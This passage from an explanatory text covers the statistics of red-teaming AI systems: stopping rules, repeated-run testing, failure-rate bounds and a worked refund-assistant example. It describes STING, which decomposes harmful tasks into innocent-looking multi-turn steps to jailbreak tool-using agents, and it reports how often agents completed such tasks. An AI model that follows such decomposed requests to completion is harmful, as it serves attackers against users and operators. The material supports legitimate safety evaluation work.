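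One sensible stopping rule is still to end this search when the next new class is likely to cost more to find than it is worth. If each of the chatbot's tests costs ten cents, a new class costs about $83 at a discovery probability of 0.12 percent and about $1,000 at 0.01 percent. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* makes a similar comparison for software. It compares the costs of running the tests, handling the bugs and setting up the system with the expected cost of responding to vulnerabilities that fuzzing would have prevented.

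Testing may need to continue after one search stops. In December 2024, a researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a widely used media framework that had undergone seven years of continuous fuzzing. According to GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*, the project had only two active fuzzers, covering about 19 percent of its code. OpenSSL, by comparison, had 139 fuzzers. A third fuzzer aimed at other code would probably have helped GStreamer more than running the same two for longer. Similarly, once a shop's attacker model stops finding new excuses, money may be better spent on a search that uses other languages or longer conversations.

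### How quickly each goal fails

A tester with a fixed list of goals can measure how much effort each one takes. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) did this for AI agents that use tools. Its system, STING, invents an innocent-looking persona, divides a harmful task into steps and pursues them over as many as ten turns of conversation. If the plan fails, STING tries another, up to ten plans per request. The test used 44 harmful tasks, each worded in four ways, for a total of 176 requests.

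Talokar and colleagues used the Kaplan-Meier method from medical research to plot the share of requests that had succeeded by each successive plan. The method counts each request only for as long as testers were still trying to make it succeed. This matters because the budget for a request may run out before anyone knows whether another plan would have worked, just as some patients leave a medical study before anyone knows whether they will recover.

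Suppose the first plan breaks 20 of 100 goals, and the second breaks eight of the other 80. The budget for 40 of the 72 remaining goals then runs out, and the third plan breaks four of the last 32. The estimated share of goals that would survive three plans is

(1 − 20/100) · (1 − 8/80) · (1 − 4/32) = 0.63.

The other 37 percent would fail by the third plan. Counting the 40 abandoned goals as safe would give only 32 percent. The method assumes that the abandoned goals were no harder than the rest, so a tester who abandons the goals that look hopeless will overestimate the share that fail.

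In the STING experiment, every unbroken request received all ten plans, so the curve is the share of requests broken so far. It still contains more information than a final success rate. Suppose two agents both fail on 60 percent of requests within ten plans, but one fails at the first plan and the other only at the tenth. The first is much easier to exploit. Talokar and colleagues measure this difference by adding up the share broken after each plan, which gives 6.0 for the first agent and 0.6 for the second.

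The curves also help testers choose a budget. STING scores how much of each harmful task an agent completes and keeps the best result across all plans. Going from five plans to ten raised the average score from 67.8 to 72.7 for Qwen3-Next and from 28.0 to 32.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, both models from 2025. These gains are small, but a tester who stopped at five plans would have missed some harmful behavior in both agents.

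### Prompts that fail only on repeated runs

More plans won't help if the tester stops testing each prompt too early. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, September 2026) reports the results of running 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark five times each, and then 150 times each in a separate run.

| Model | Unsafe replies, 5 runs | Unsafe replies, 150 runs | Failing prompts, 5 runs | Failing prompts, 150 runs |
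|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.50% | 7.54% | 771 | 1,554 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.63% | 0.63% | 84 | 290 |

Five runs per prompt were enough to estimate the overall share of unsafe replies, but they missed about half of Qwen's failing prompts and more than two thirds of Gemma's. A prompt that fails in 1 percent of runs has a 5 percent chance of failing at least once in five runs and a 78 percent chance in 150. A stable average failure rate therefore doesn't show that a tester has found every prompt that can fail.

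Some of the additional failures may be mistakes by the judge. If it wrongly flagged one safe reply in 1,000, 14 percent of prompts that get only safe replies would appear to fail at least once in 150 runs. That is close to the 16 percent of Qwen's prompts that passed the first five runs and failed later. For Gemma, the figure was 3.8 percent, so the judge can't have made mistakes that often on Gemma's replies, but it may have made more on Qwen's. In a check of 200 replies, a person agreed with 81 percent of the judge's failure verdicts. A tester should read the flagged reply before treating a prompt with one failure in 150 runs as dangerous.

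Running every prompt 150 times takes a lot of compute, so Broadwater and Broadwater trained a model to predict which apparently safe prompts would fail later, using only each prompt's text and the results of its first five runs. Testing the 10 percent of prompts that it ranked highest would have found 25 percent of Qwen's later failures and 19 percent of Gemma's. For Qwen, a much simpler method, choosing the prompts most similar to ones that had already failed, did almost as well.

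Even 150 runs can't show how a product will behave when customers send millions of messages. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 messages, ten fail more than 0.1% of the time, and one of those fails more than 1% of the time. If the pattern continues, one message in 10,000 fails more than 10% of the time. The test probably included no such message, but a million customer messages would include about 100.

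These forecasts depend on the pattern continuing beyond the data. Böhme suggests studying extreme value theory, a set of statistical methods for unusually large observations, to estimate the risk of rare program behavior. These methods need enough extreme cases. When Spangher and colleagues tried to estimate the highest score that any prompt could reach, the fitted curve returned the highest score already in the sample on every benchmark.

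### What a clean run permits

If a campaign finds no failures at all, there are no failure classes to count, but a simple bound is still available. Suppose each test independently has a probability *p* of failing. The chance of no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*.

If the refund assistant passed 3,000 independent tests without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.1 percent, or one failure in 1,000. A higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time. The rule of three approximates this bound by dividing three by the number of tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates an upper bound of 0.57 percent for zero failures in 520 prompts, the size of a common benchmark.

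*When To Stop Fuzzing*, a chapter of The Fuzzing Book, explains another approach for software, called Good-Turing. The tester counts every kind of behavior, including harmless ones. A first failure would be a new kind of behavior, so its probability can't exceed that of seeing any new kind. But if 12 kinds of harmless reply each appeared once in 10,000 tests, this method gives a limit of about 0.12 percent, compared with 0.03 percent from the rule of three. The rule of three is usually better when tests are independent and the judge is reliable.

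Even with a low bound on the failure rate, a tester may not be able to tell a safe model from an unsafe one. Kaur compares a model that fails once in 1,000 attempts with one that fails half as often. The first would pass all 520 prompts 59 percent of the time and the second 77 percent, so a clean result is only weak evidence for the safer model. A tester needs about 3,000 prompts to keep the chance of passing a model that fails once in 1,000 attempts below 5 percent, and about 300,000 for a model that fails once in 100,000.

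These numbers count independent tests, and most campaigns have fewer of those than they have prompts. If prompts come in groups of *m* similar ones, a standard correction divides the number of tests by

1 + (*m* − 1) · ρ,

where ρ measures how strongly results within a group agree. With 400 templates, 25 versions of each and ρ = 0.1, a campaign of 10,000 prompts has the weight of about 2,900 independent ones. The bound rises from 0.03 to about 0.1 percent. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends modelling the dependence directly. The judge matters as well. If it misses half of all failures, the bound on the true failure rate doubles.

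An adaptive campaign needs a different calculation. Kaur argues that an expert who sends 100 messages, choosing each one based on the previous reply, has run one trial. A second trial would have to start with a different person or random seed and no shared knowledge. Thirty campaigns without a success would therefore put an upper limit of about 10 percent on the chance that the next one succeeds, however many messages each contained.

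One adaptive campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts if it reliably distinguishes safe assistants from unsafe ones. If a campaign reports a failure 90 percent of the time on an unsafe assistant and 10 percent of the time on a safe one, a run with no reported failures cuts the odds that the assistant is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the rates were 90 percent and 85 percent, the same result would cut the odds by only a third. To estimate these rates, the shop can run the campaign repeatedly on copies of the assistant with planted faults and on a version whose payment tool blocks unapproved refunds.

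These bounds apply only to the source of the tests. If the shop tests 3,000 messages drawn at random from last month's customer conversations and finds no failures, the resulting bound applies to next month's customers only if they send a similar mix of messages. Kaur compared two safety benchmarks with 9,089 messages from real users and found that the benchmarks clearly differed from ordinary use. The comparison included no collection of real attacks, so it can't show how well the benchmarks represent attackers.

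The average failure rate matters little to an attacker. Three thousand clean tests would support the claim that fewer than one in 1,000 messages from the same source causes an unapproved payment. Even if that is true, a customer who knows the rare token sequence could get a payment every time. More clean tests from the same source would lower the bound, but that customer would succeed just as often.
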